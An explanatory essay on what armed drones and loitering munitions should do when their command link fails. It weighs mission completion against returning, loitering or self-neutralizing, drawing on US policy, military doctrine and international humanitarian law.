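# What armed uncrewed systems should do when communications fail: stop safely or complete the mission

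## What happens when an armed drone loses contact

Armed uncrewed systems are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry weapons and have nobody on board. Most depend on a radio or satellite connection to receive commands from operators at a control station and send back video. When the connection breaks, which engineers call lost link, nobody can steer the vehicle, approve an attack or call one off. The vehicle then follows the default behavior its maker or operators set beforehand. This setting determines whether the vehicle comes back, as it does on a camera drone, and also whether and where a warhead goes off.

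Civil drones also lose contact, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) of the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, divides the link into an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that carries its status back. An operator who loses only the uplink can watch an attack but not stop it, while one who loses only the downlink can still send commands but can't see what the aircraft is doing. In either case, the aircraft should fly a preplanned maneuver. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice for air traffic controllers, lists the minimum contents of such a plan, including a route, points to circle, altitudes, and places to end the flight if recovery looks unfeasible. The details vary a good deal. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a graduate project at George Mason University, began from the complaint that manufacturers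 and operators used different procedures, so controllers had trouble predicting what a disconnected aircraft would do.

### Three kinds of signal loss

"The drone lost signal" can mean three different things, and they leave the aircraft in very different shape.

If only the command link fails, the aircraft still has its position and can follow a route, circle a point or fly home, but it cannot receive new orders. A brief gap in the signal is at first indistinguishable from one that will last the rest of the flight, so the autopilot runs a timer before responding. On the Astro, the drone in Freefly's *Flight part 3*, the timer runs for half a second by default. On the Evo Tactical, the aircraft in DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, it runs for 60 seconds. At 100 kilometers an hour, an aircraft flies about 14 meters in half a second and nearly 1.7 kilometers in 60 seconds. Distance,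 hills and jamming (drowning out the radio signal) can all break the link, and sometimes the crew expects the break. The Evo Tactical, for example, can fly beyond radio range, since DeltaQuad lists its maximum flight range as 245 kilometers and its maximum radio range as 80.

When an aircraft loses only satellite navigation, the crew can still command it and see through its camera, but it has no dependable fix on its own position. The Astro then shows a warning and switches to a mode that holds altitude or gives the pilot manual control. Freefly notes that the automatic landing mode also needs GPS, so it becomes unavailable too. Spoofing, the sending of false navigation signals, can be worse than jamming. A jammed receiver reports that it has no fix, but a spoofed one may report a good fix in the wrong place, in which case no failsafe starts.

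A drone that loses its control link and satellite navigation at the same time also loses most of its cautious options. TacLink C2, a vendor of drone software, warns that an aircraft with poor satellite reception may start its return without a correct position for "home". If both fail on a drone flown by the civil operator DroneUp and the link has not come back after 15 seconds, the crew writes down the last known battery level, altitude, time, heading and speed, and goes out to look for the aircraft. Military drones can carry substitutes for satellite navigation. Inertial navigation estimates position by adding up measured accelerations, but it drifts as errors accumulate. A camera can also match the ground against stored images. At least one of these substitutes must work for any default that requires the drone to fly to a particular place.

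### The defaults, from most to least cautious

Owners of the Evo Tactical, an ordinary drone made by DeltaQuad, can set it to respond to a loss of contact by ignoring it, holding position, returning, landing, switching off its controllers (which can release a parachute) or shutting off its motors. The default is to return, which DeltaQuad notes is required by many local laws. But if the drone is flying a mission plan, the default is to continue the plan, because DeltaQuad expects crews to lose contact when they fly with the "stealth switch" on.

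A weapon adds a question that this menu leaves out, namely what happens to the warhead. With that included there are six main choices:

1. Self-neutralize. The weapon disarms, disables or destroys itself. This needs a fuze that can go back to a safe state, or a way to wreck the weapon, plus a trigger that works without any outside signal. It needs no navigation, and a one-way weapon can do it.
2. Land. The aircraft comes down where it is. It needs a controlled descent and usually a position fix, and it delivers an intact weapon to whoever holds that ground. Many one-way weapons have no means of landing, so for them this amounts to a crash.
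3. Return. The aircraft needs a position, a stored home point, enough fuel for the trip and somewhere to put down with a live warhead aboard. For most one-way weapons this is unavailable. Even on aircraft that can do it, it sometimes fails: Mark, in *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, describes a US Army Shadow drone that lost its link and did not come back.
4. Loiter until contact returns or the fuel runs out. This needs a position fix, or at least stable circling, and fuel to spare. One-way loitering munitions do it well. It always needs a second default behind it, for the moment when the fuel is gone.
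5. Continue to a preselected target, meaning one that an authorized person chose before the link failed. Against a bridge, coordinates and good navigation are enough. Against a truck, the weapon needs a camera or other seeker, with software that keeps hold of that one truck.
6. Continue and choose new targets. On top of everything above, the weapon needs sensors and software that detect and classify objects, and some rule about what it may attack and where.

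Makers now advertise much of the equipment for the last two. The US manufacturer AeroVironment says in *Switchblade 600 Block 2* that an onboard processor lets the munition "detect, classify, and engage" fixed or moving targets, and it promises mission success despite jamming. These are sales claims, and they do not make clear whether a person must approve the strike.

An armed drone also needs a rule for what to do when the link comes back. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* documents a widely used open-source autopilot that takes one action after a short interruption and another, usually return to launch, after a longer one. If the signal then recovers, the aircraft does not automatically resume what it was doing, so a brief loss of signal can end a sortie unless someone intervenes.

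### One sortie, phase by phase

Loitering munitions make these choices hardest. They are armed drones that can wait over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. Breiner and Ferran (2024), in *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, written for NATO's munitions safety center, call them a hybrid of missile and drone. Crews can retrieve and reuse some of them, but most are not meant to be recovered, which distinguishes them from other drones of their size, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017).

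A one-way munition roughly like the Switchblade 600 launches from a tube, like a mortar shell. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* explains that the operator plots waypoints on a map and the onboard computer does the flying. Over the search area, the operator looks through the camera, picks a target and commits the munition to a dive. Until impact, the operator can use a "wave-off", which Seapower (2020) describes as a way to abort if operators spot non-combatants too close to the target. Because the wave-off is a command sent over the communications link, the operator can't abort the strike if the link is lost.

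The table shows what each default action leads to when the command link drops but satellite navigation still works. It includes return and landing, which only a minority of munitions can do.

| Default | Just after launch | In transit | During the search | In the final dive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-neutralize | Falls inert near its own crew | Falls inert somewhere on the route | Falls inert near the enemy | Hits at speed, without the explosion |
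| Land | Comes down near its own crew | Comes down on ground nobody checked | Comes down among possible targets | Has too little height left |
| Return | Short flight back | Flight back, fuel permitting | Flight back, if the search left enough fuel | Must first pull out of the dive |
| Loiter | Circles over its own side | Circles partway along the route | Goes on circling, as before | Must first pull out of the dive |
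| Continue to preselected target | Flies on only if the crew entered a target before launch | Same | Attacks only if the operator has already marked a target | Completes the dive |
| Continue and choose new targets | Flies to the area and hunts alone | Same | Picks and attacks a target that nobody approved | Completes the dive, or may switch targets if it loses the first |

Just after launch, the crew are most at risk because the munition could fall or circle near the tube. A short delay before the warhead arms probably protects them better than any lost-link setting.

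When a munition loses contact in transit, what it can do next depends on the kind of target. If the crew entered the coordinates of a fuel depot before launch, the munition can reach it without further communication. If the crew planned to fly it out and search for a target, it has no preselected target and can't follow the instruction "continue to the preselected target". The designer then has to specify one of the other five defaults as a fallback.

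The last two rows differ most when contact is lost during the search, before a person has picked a target. A munition with the fifth default has nothing to attack, so it waits or neutralizes itself. One with the sixth selects a target itself, using the same camera picture the operator had.

The choice of default matters less during the final dive, because a person has already chosen the target and only seconds remain. The default may not even start in time. If a munition waits sixty seconds before it treats the link as lost, and the dive takes ten, it will hit first. But the operator can no longer call off the strike, which matters if a bus pulls up beside the target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way, with people piloting the munition for most of the flight and guidance that could keep following a selected target if the connection dropped, according to Just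 Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The difference between the fifth and sixth defaults is also the main distinction in US policy, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular phrases "human in the loop" and "human out of the loop", and counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. A weapon that keeps flying after it loses contact is therefore not necessarily autonomous.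 In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and Just Security reports that each drone could still adjust its flight path after it lost the pilot's signal.

The operator-supervised weapon ("human on the loop") falls between the two. It selects targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. Losing the link is particularly awkward for this category because supervision depends on it. Without the link, the human is in practice out of the loop, unless the weapon's default withdraws permission to attack.

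The boundary is unclear in some cases, even as written. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether a person selected the single tank now sitting under a tree. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the update may resolve the question.

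Weapons that can choose their own targets also predate the current debate. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, searches for radar emitters and dives on them. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, contrast it with most loitering munitions on the market, which makers advertise as needing an operator to approve each strike over a two-way datalink. They say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded systems like the Harpy in an autonomous mode. More recent cases are also unclear. Ukrainian intelligence calls the Russian V2U autonomous. Some analysts said the same of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this.

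### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A fail-safe device goes to a harmless state when something breaks. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Fail-deadly is a term from nuclear strategy for an arsenal that fires if it loses contact with headquarters. The first four defaults above are fail-safe because losing the link stops the attack, while the last two are fail-deadly because they let it proceed. However, the safety of loitering depends on what happens when the fuel runs out.

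It is less clear what "safe" means when a drone carries a warhead. In civil aviation it mostly means predictable, and the FAA definition reproduced in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure* calls for terminating the flight if a positive link cannot be established. Terminating an armed drone's flight drops a munition on whatever lies below, and if the disarming mechanism fails, someone may find it still armed months later. A return flight keeps the warhead away from the enemy but brings it toward friendly troops. A completed strike leaves no unexploded munition behind, but is the worst outcome if the target was wrong. Breiner and Ferran found that no existing NATO safety program fits these weapons well, and knew of no loitering munition developed to airworthiness rules. The Department of Defense does not equate safety with holding fire either. Its directive lists jamming and degraded communications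 among the causes of failure, and says that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

There are three main positions on what an armed drone should do by default when it loses contact. The first is that it should complete its mission, at least against preselected targets. The second, more cautious position is that it should return, wait, land or neutralize itself. The third is that the default should vary with the phase of the mission, the target and what the weapon can still verify. Supporters of these positions disagree about how enemy jamming affects the trade-off between stopping safely and completing the mission, how reliably a disconnected weapon finds the right target, whether such weapons widen wars, who should choose the default, and whether competing armed forces would keep a cautious one.

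## The case for completing the mission

People who want a weapon to carry on after it loses contact usually write about how depending on the link weakens a force, and seldom about lost-link settings themselves. For example, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in a 2026 paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that today's uncrewed systems share "one critical weakness: the tether", meaning the link to the operator. Once it breaks, they write, most of these machines become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". Bondar and Mande want machines that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including finding the target and choosing how to strike it.

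Their paper supports mission completion less directly than this suggests. It is mostly about software for coordinating large numbers of drones, and they propose no lost-link setting. They write that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy of this kind from end to end, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. They also warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", but the remedy they propose is experiments in US training and exercises.

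Ukrainian crews use more modest technology today. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies battlefield lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described a feature called target lock to Business Insider, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*. Like the guidance on earlier Switchblades, target lock keeps the drone on a target the operator has already marked if jamming cuts the link. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which covers the same interview, this happens in the last seconds of flight. The link can also fail without jamming. Crews command the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, through an onboard Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can make the antenna lose the satellite. Zhluktenko added that every system now at the front still has a human substantially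 in the control loop. The current practice that supporters can cite is therefore mostly attacks on preselected targets.

### A force that stops when jammed gives the enemy a cheap defense

If every drone in an army turns back when its link drops, the enemy can protect a headquarters with a jammer instead of shooting the drones down, and can reuse it against later drones. Each drone that turns back also wastes a sortie and its crew's time. Bondar and Mande estimate that a single hit by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including an engineer for the payload and a commander who approves the attack. They also estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so an army with this setting could lose most of its striking power wherever the enemy switched on enough jammers.

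In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), David Petraeus, the retired US general who commanded coalition forces in Iraq, and his co-author Flanagan conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They write that Ukrainian crews routinely launch knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof their links within minutes, so success depends on how well the crew programmed the software that takes over. The Atlantic Council likewise advises US forces to assume that their communications will be degraded or absent in the next major conflict.

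One reply is to protect the link instead. Jake Steckler, who served as a US Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot, which radio jamming can't disrupt. He treats this as one response among several. According to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Russia now uses mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, for precision strikes on Kyiv. Petraeus and Flanagan describe a December 2024 attack on Russian positions near Kharkiv in which a Ukrainian brigade used only uncrewed systems, all controlled by human pilots, and lost none to jamming. They credit careful planning and disciplined communications. These methods make lost links rarer, but cables have limited range and relays can fail, so every force still needs a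 setting for drones that lose contact.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses this argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He grants that an enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. But he says that leaving the permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

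This argument is persuasive for a weapon that has also lost its position or its clear view of the target. It is less persuasive for a munition whose camera still shows the tank an operator marked three seconds ago, because losing the command link does not affect the camera image. Oktenli himself would let a cut-off weapon keep attacking some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. The cheap-defense argument is therefore strong for marked targets. For a munition that is still searching, it establishes only that stopping has a drawback, which one still has to weigh against the chance of hitting the wrong thing.

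### The human judgment came before launch

Armed forces have long used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells. Many heavy torpedoes are guided through a wire, and if it breaks they continue using their own sonar. Few people regard using these weapons as giving up human control, because a person chose the target, the weapon and the moment. On this view, a drone that loses its link partway through a mission is in the same position as a shell that has been fired.

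US policy leaves room for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they must control it manually. Steckler points out that American weapons had target recognition and terminal guidance decades before modern AI, and that the main change is how cheaply and widely armies can now install them. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300.

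The comparison with a shell holds for a drone in its final dive at a marked target. If anything, the drone does better, since it can follow a moving tank. The comparison also holds over longer flights when the target is fixed, because a bomber parked on an airfield in the morning will probably still be there an hour later and will still be a military target. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones in Operation Spiderweb lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target.

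The comparison with anti-tank missiles fails for a weapon that searches for hours. An anti-tank missile might fly for 15 seconds. A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 200 meters in that time, so the gunner has seen more or less what the missile will hit. A munition that searches for three hours at 100 kilometers an hour, with a camera that covers a strip 400 meters wide, can search 120 square kilometers, and the same car could have driven in from 150 kilometers away. The person who launched the munition approved a description, such as "armored vehicle", and software selects whatever matches it, so nobody has looked at the target before the munition attacks it.

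Even Petraeus and Flanagan, who want weapons that act independently from launch, rely on limits that the commander sets in advance. They distinguish this autonomy from that of a cruise missile on a set path to a fixed location. The Pentagon's directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon with no link can't get that input, so it has to stop at those limits.

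Supporters can defend the comparison with artillery by limiting the time and area of the search. A weapon that searches two kilometers of trench for ten minutes, in a district that civilians left a year ago, is not so different from an artillery barrage on the same ground. That seems right, but this narrower comparison doesn't cover a weapon that searches for hours.

In the summer of 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, described a Russian Molniya, a cheap strike drone, that had hit a Ukrainian facility and turned out to have a camera and a computer but no control antenna. "Navigation, target acquisition and the attack will become fully autonomous," he predicted, as quoted in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026). The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, since its crew could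 have entered a location for it to fly to. But a weapon built this way has no communications link to lose, so people can exercise judgment only before launch, and that judgment can be limited.

The other case is worse. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computing module from the wreckage, with the object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable. Whoever loaded that software decided before launch what kinds of object to attack, but that decision had nothing to do with the three people who died.

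### Armies already expect cut-off units to act on the commander's intent

Western armies expect a platoon to carry on when its radio fails, and they train for this under the name of mission command. A superior explains what the operation should achieve, and subordinates work out how, especially when they can't ask. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, War on the Rocks, 2025) cites the US Army's definition, which rests on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and the commander's intent. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes jammed radios and failing satellites as conditions a good force should be able to fight through in this way. On this argument, if we expect a lieutenant who loses contact to show initiative, it is odd to demand that a drone in the same position give up.

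*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, is the most careful attempt to apply this to drones. It treats the "key tasks" as the useful part of intent. These are the significant things a force must do to reach the commander's end state, and planners can write them as discrete instructions and load them before launch.

In his example, a ground unit must find enemy systems from a ranked list in areas that planners have marked. Jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch. Each drone switches to its stored tasks, flies to the marked areas in order, and compares its camera images with the list. If it finds a match, it estimates the map coordinates. It then flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until it regains contact and can report. Other units can then fire on the target.

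So the drone in this example carries out its commander's intent without attacking anything. Corbett notes that it would strike only if destroying the target were a key task, and he says the use of lethal force without explicit human approval is still disputed, particularly where civilians live. Supporters of mission completion can use his method for navigation and search, but he doesn't give them an argument for the strike.

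They also need the machine to understand intent in something like the way a subordinate does. A lieutenant might be ordered to blow up a bridge so that enemy tanks can't cross, then lose radio contact and find his own side's wounded retreating over it. He would leave the bridge standing because he knows the order's purpose. A munition given the bridge's coordinates would destroy it, because its instructions contain the key task but not the reason for it. Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of intent to turn into machine instructions.

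A commander can add conditions. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest authorizing strikes on enemy armor that moves within a defined corridor, but requiring human confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital or school. Once the link fails, no confirmation can arrive, so near a hospital or school this rule amounts to an order to hold fire. Petraeus and Flanagan also want commanders to specify what the system should do in situations nobody anticipated. Because those situations can't be listed in advance, the instruction has to be a general fallback, and advocates of caution would say it should be to stop.

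More capable software might narrow the gap. Steckler writes that developers are working on systems that combine camera images with reasoning in language, which might notice the wounded on the bridge. So far, Steckler adds, these systems are largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Reasoning models also decide far too slowly for battle when they run on hardware small enough for a drone. The companies that build the largest models disagree about which military uses to allow. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic resisted, arguing that today's leading systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. SecurityWeek reported in March 2026 that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said he could not negotiate separate exceptions for missile defense, drone swarms and everything else the military might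 need over 20 years.

Trust is harder to program. In *Mission Command* (2025), US Air Force Captain Benjamin Daniels presents trust, shared awareness and an understanding of intent as the basis of the mission command philosophy. A commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they have trained together and partly because the lieutenant will have to explain his actions afterward. A munition cannot explain its actions, so responsibility returns to the people who programmed and launched it. Petraeus and Flanagan accept this and ask for far more rigorous planning than a human subordinate would need. That may well be enough for a narrow task, such as destroying a particular radar on an empty hill, where understanding the commander's intent would add little.

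### Stopping has victims too

A weapon that stops when it loses communications can endanger the soldiers who were counting on its strike. If a machine gun has pinned down a platoon and the munition flying toward it loses contact, the gun keeps firing while the munition circles and waits. Near Kharkiv, the uncrewed assault kept Ukrainian soldiers from being exposed during its opening phase. If jamming had stopped the machines, infantry might have had to go in their place.

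Stopping could also harm civilians if the army uses a less accurate weapon instead. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk of collateral damage. If that is true of a particular munition, stopping it and shelling a village instead could put civilians at greater risk.

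Drones that lose their link can also endanger people on the ground. Bondar and Mande describe drones that fall or drift, possibly with live warheads, because they depend on an operator and have no adequate fallback. The wrecks can stay dangerous for a long time. A drone that lands under control or flies home doesn't fall or drift, so the danger they describe is a reason to have a plan for a lost link. It counts against a cautious plan only if that plan ends in a crash with the warhead still armed.

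Some invented numbers help to weigh these harms. Suppose that hitting the right target would save B soldiers on average, that hitting the wrong one would kill H bystanders, and that stopping would kill F people through a fall or a leftover warhead. Completing the mission then costs fewer lives than stopping if the probability of hitting the right target is greater than

(H − F) / (B + H).

Suppose a mistaken strike would kill the four passengers of a car (H = 4), and a drone that aborts and falls would kill 0.01 people on average (F = 0.01). If the strike would save two soldiers under fire, completing the mission is the better choice once the weapon is right about two times in three. If it would hit a supply truck and save 0.1 soldiers on average, the weapon has to be right about 97 percent of the time. Setting F to zero barely changes either figure, so the risk from a falling drone matters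 little over thinly populated ground.

The formula gives a soldier and a bystander equal weight, which many people would reject, and giving bystanders more weight raises both thresholds. It also requires an honest estimate of accuracy. Steckler quotes Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but "can make mistakes". The biggest problem for any single default is that the urgency of the strike matters a great deal and the munition cannot assess it, while the crew can, at least at launch. The harm to waiting troops is therefore a good reason to let a crew choose completion when a platoon is under fire, but not to choose it on every sortie.

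### A returning drone can reveal its launch site

A drone that flies straight home leads the enemy to the people who launched it. The enemy can follow it with radar or with another drone that can keep up. Even partial tracks help, because if two drones are returning to the same point from different directions, the enemy can extend their courses to find where they cross. An error of two degrees in a heading measured 10 kilometers out shifts the line by only about 350 meters at the home point, which leaves an area small enough to search. For an army short of trained crews, losing a crew can matter much more than losing a drone. Corbett doesn't discuss this weakness in his reconnaissance drone, which flies toward its operator until the link comes back.

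A drone that flies straight back to its launch point can lead an enemy to its crew, but the crew can set the home point elsewhere and give the drone a route with turns, much as civil lost-link plans already specify routes and holding points. The crew can also move after launch. An enemy may already have located them from their radio transmissions while the link still worked. Most one-way munitions can't return, so their options are to strike, wait or self-neutralize, and a munition that disarms itself over a field doesn't reveal where its crew is.

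## The case for returning, waiting or self-neutralizing

Someone watching an attack over a working link can notice a mistake and stop the attack. Supporters of a cautious default argue that this safeguard is lost when the link fails. Their argument doesn't depend on software aiming worse than people do, because even a rare error becomes more dangerous when nobody can interrupt it.

### The harm grows until a person can intervene

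In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do after it goes wrong and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead size, number of shots, speed and range, and on the delay before someone steps in. If the communications link fails permanently, that delay lasts until the weapon hits something, runs out of ammunition or comes down.

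Scharre considers what would happen if two radar-homing weapons mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its operator has chosen, so it would make the mistake only if the wrong object entered its narrow field of view during that time. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to encounter an object it will misidentify. A crew that discovers the fault can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with the same fault would be worse, because it could carry several missiles and stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

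A one-way munition can attack only one wrong target, so the argument matters more when an army launches many that run the same software. Suppose it launches 200, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about two wrong attacks, and the chance of more than ten is below one in 100,000. If the errors all come from one shared flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing that day, the average is still two, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 200 munitions attack the wrong target. Scharre notes that people rarely fail this way, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. He writes that when American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the operators at least kept the errors from killing their own side on a large scale.

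Testing helps less than one might hope. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter, a campaign with a million such encounters would produce about 100 of these attacks, though an official who hears only the rate may reasonably think the weapon safe. Organizations are also bad at estimating small risks. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the working engineers giving the higher estimates.

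If all of a force's munitions have the same cautious settings, enough jamming can also stop them all at once, which can lose a battle. Commanders can sometimes respond with other weapons, but they can't undo a mass attack on the wrong targets.

Scharre's argument does not support stopping in every case. Under his "fail-safe" rule, a vehicle that loses communications may still strike targets that a person authorized beforehand, but it may not use lethal force against anything else, even to defend itself. His "fail-dangerous" rule adds limited lethal self-defense, and only "fail-deadly" lets the vehicle attack new targets. His case is therefore mainly against weapons that keep choosing targets on their own. To oppose strikes on preselected targets as well, supporters of caution must also argue that the crew's information may be out of date.

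### What a disconnected weapon cannot find out

A crew approves a strike based on what it knows at the time. After the link drops, civilians may arrive, the target may move or surrender, a commander may withdraw the order, or a ceasefire may begin. Onboard sensors could in principle detect some of these changes. For example, a camera might detect a bus beside the target if its software is trained to recognize buses.

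Surrender is harder to recognize. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses the problem. A soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front stops being a lawful target once they give it back, though it looks the same.

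No camera can detect a withdrawn order or a ceasefire. If the crew knows before launch that a ceasefire begins at midnight, it can set the munition to expire at 11:50 p.m. It can't do this if negotiators agree to a ceasefire while the munition is in the air, or if a commander cancels the order because friendly troops have just taken the position.

Scharre retells a case from the 1999 Kosovo air war that shows how late a crew may find a reason to abort a strike. An American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported coordinates of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Reviewers of the tape later found a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing they could positively identify as a radar. If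 the link had failed fifteen seconds before impact, the crew could not have diverted the weapon.

In general, though, the risk grows with time. Suppose a crew with a working link would find a reason to call off about 5 percent of attacks for each hour that passes. If that rate is constant, the chance that such a reason has appeared after t hours is 1 − e^(−0.05t), which is about 1 in 7,000 for a ten-second dive and 14 percent for a three-hour search. The Kosovo case suggests that the rate rises as the camera gets closer and shows more, so the figure for the dive is probably too low. Even so, the case for caution is much stronger for a long flight without contact than for a dive that a person has just ordered.

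### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC also considers the duty customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the ICRC's wording, attackers must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, which means everything practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

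Nobody can cancel an attack by a weapon they can't reach, and there are two ways to read what the rule then requires.

On the permissive reading, the law does not require a drone crew to do the impossible, just as it does not require a gunner to stop a shell already fired. Article 57(2)(b) applies when something "becomes apparent", and losing the link gives the crew no new information about the target. A crew that made its checks before losing contact has therefore done its duty. Some legal scholars go further and argue that the rules on precautions don't require human judgment in targeting at all.

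On the strict reading, attackers must avoid losing the ability to call off a strike if they can. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British nonprofit Article 36, writes that an attacker "must be in a position to" assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. The ICRC similarly holds that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. If a crew could stay able to call off the strike by flying a drone on a fiber-optic cable instead, the law may require it to do so. The ICRC adds that neither advance instructions nor a technical feature such as self-deactivation is enough on its own to satisfy the duty.

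The two readings lead to different conclusions when the crew learns about the target from another source. Suppose a munition has lost contact on its way to a fuel depot, and a second drone, whose link still works, shows families sheltering beside the tanks. It is now apparent to the crew that the attack may be unlawful, but they can't stop it. On the permissive reading, nobody has broken the law. On the strict reading, the crew may have broken it before launch by choosing a setting that left them unable to stop the attack, when the same munition could have disarmed itself.

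The strict reading seems better because the setting was a choice and any crew flying into jamming should expect to lose the link. It is less convincing for the last seconds of a dive, or where the only alternative is artillery fire, which can't be recalled either. Since feasibility includes military considerations, even the strict reading doesn't require every attack to stop when the link is lost.

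### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The ICRC wants a new treaty to settle such questions. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when, so the ICRC argues that the user must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. For a munition that searches 120 square kilometers in three hours, the user must judge whether it would be lawful to strike anything there that might match the description "armored vehicle".

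Since hardly anyone could do that, the ICRC would restrict how long such weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. In 2021, the ICRC had called for limits on duration, area and scale, and for timely human intervention.

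The 2026 paper also requires that a weapon be able to destroy or neutralize itself if users can't monitor it and deactivate it in time. The weapon also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that it stops working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. This is close to a conservative default, but the trigger is the end of the weapon's military purpose, not the loss of the link. A munition that kept searching for targets without contact until a short timer ran out might comply, if it also met the limits on targets, area and civilians.

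The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a predefined target. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would apply to a munition that selects its own targets but not to one that flies on to a preselected depot. Existing law, including the duty to cancel an attack, would still apply to both. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is one of its reasons for wanting a treaty.

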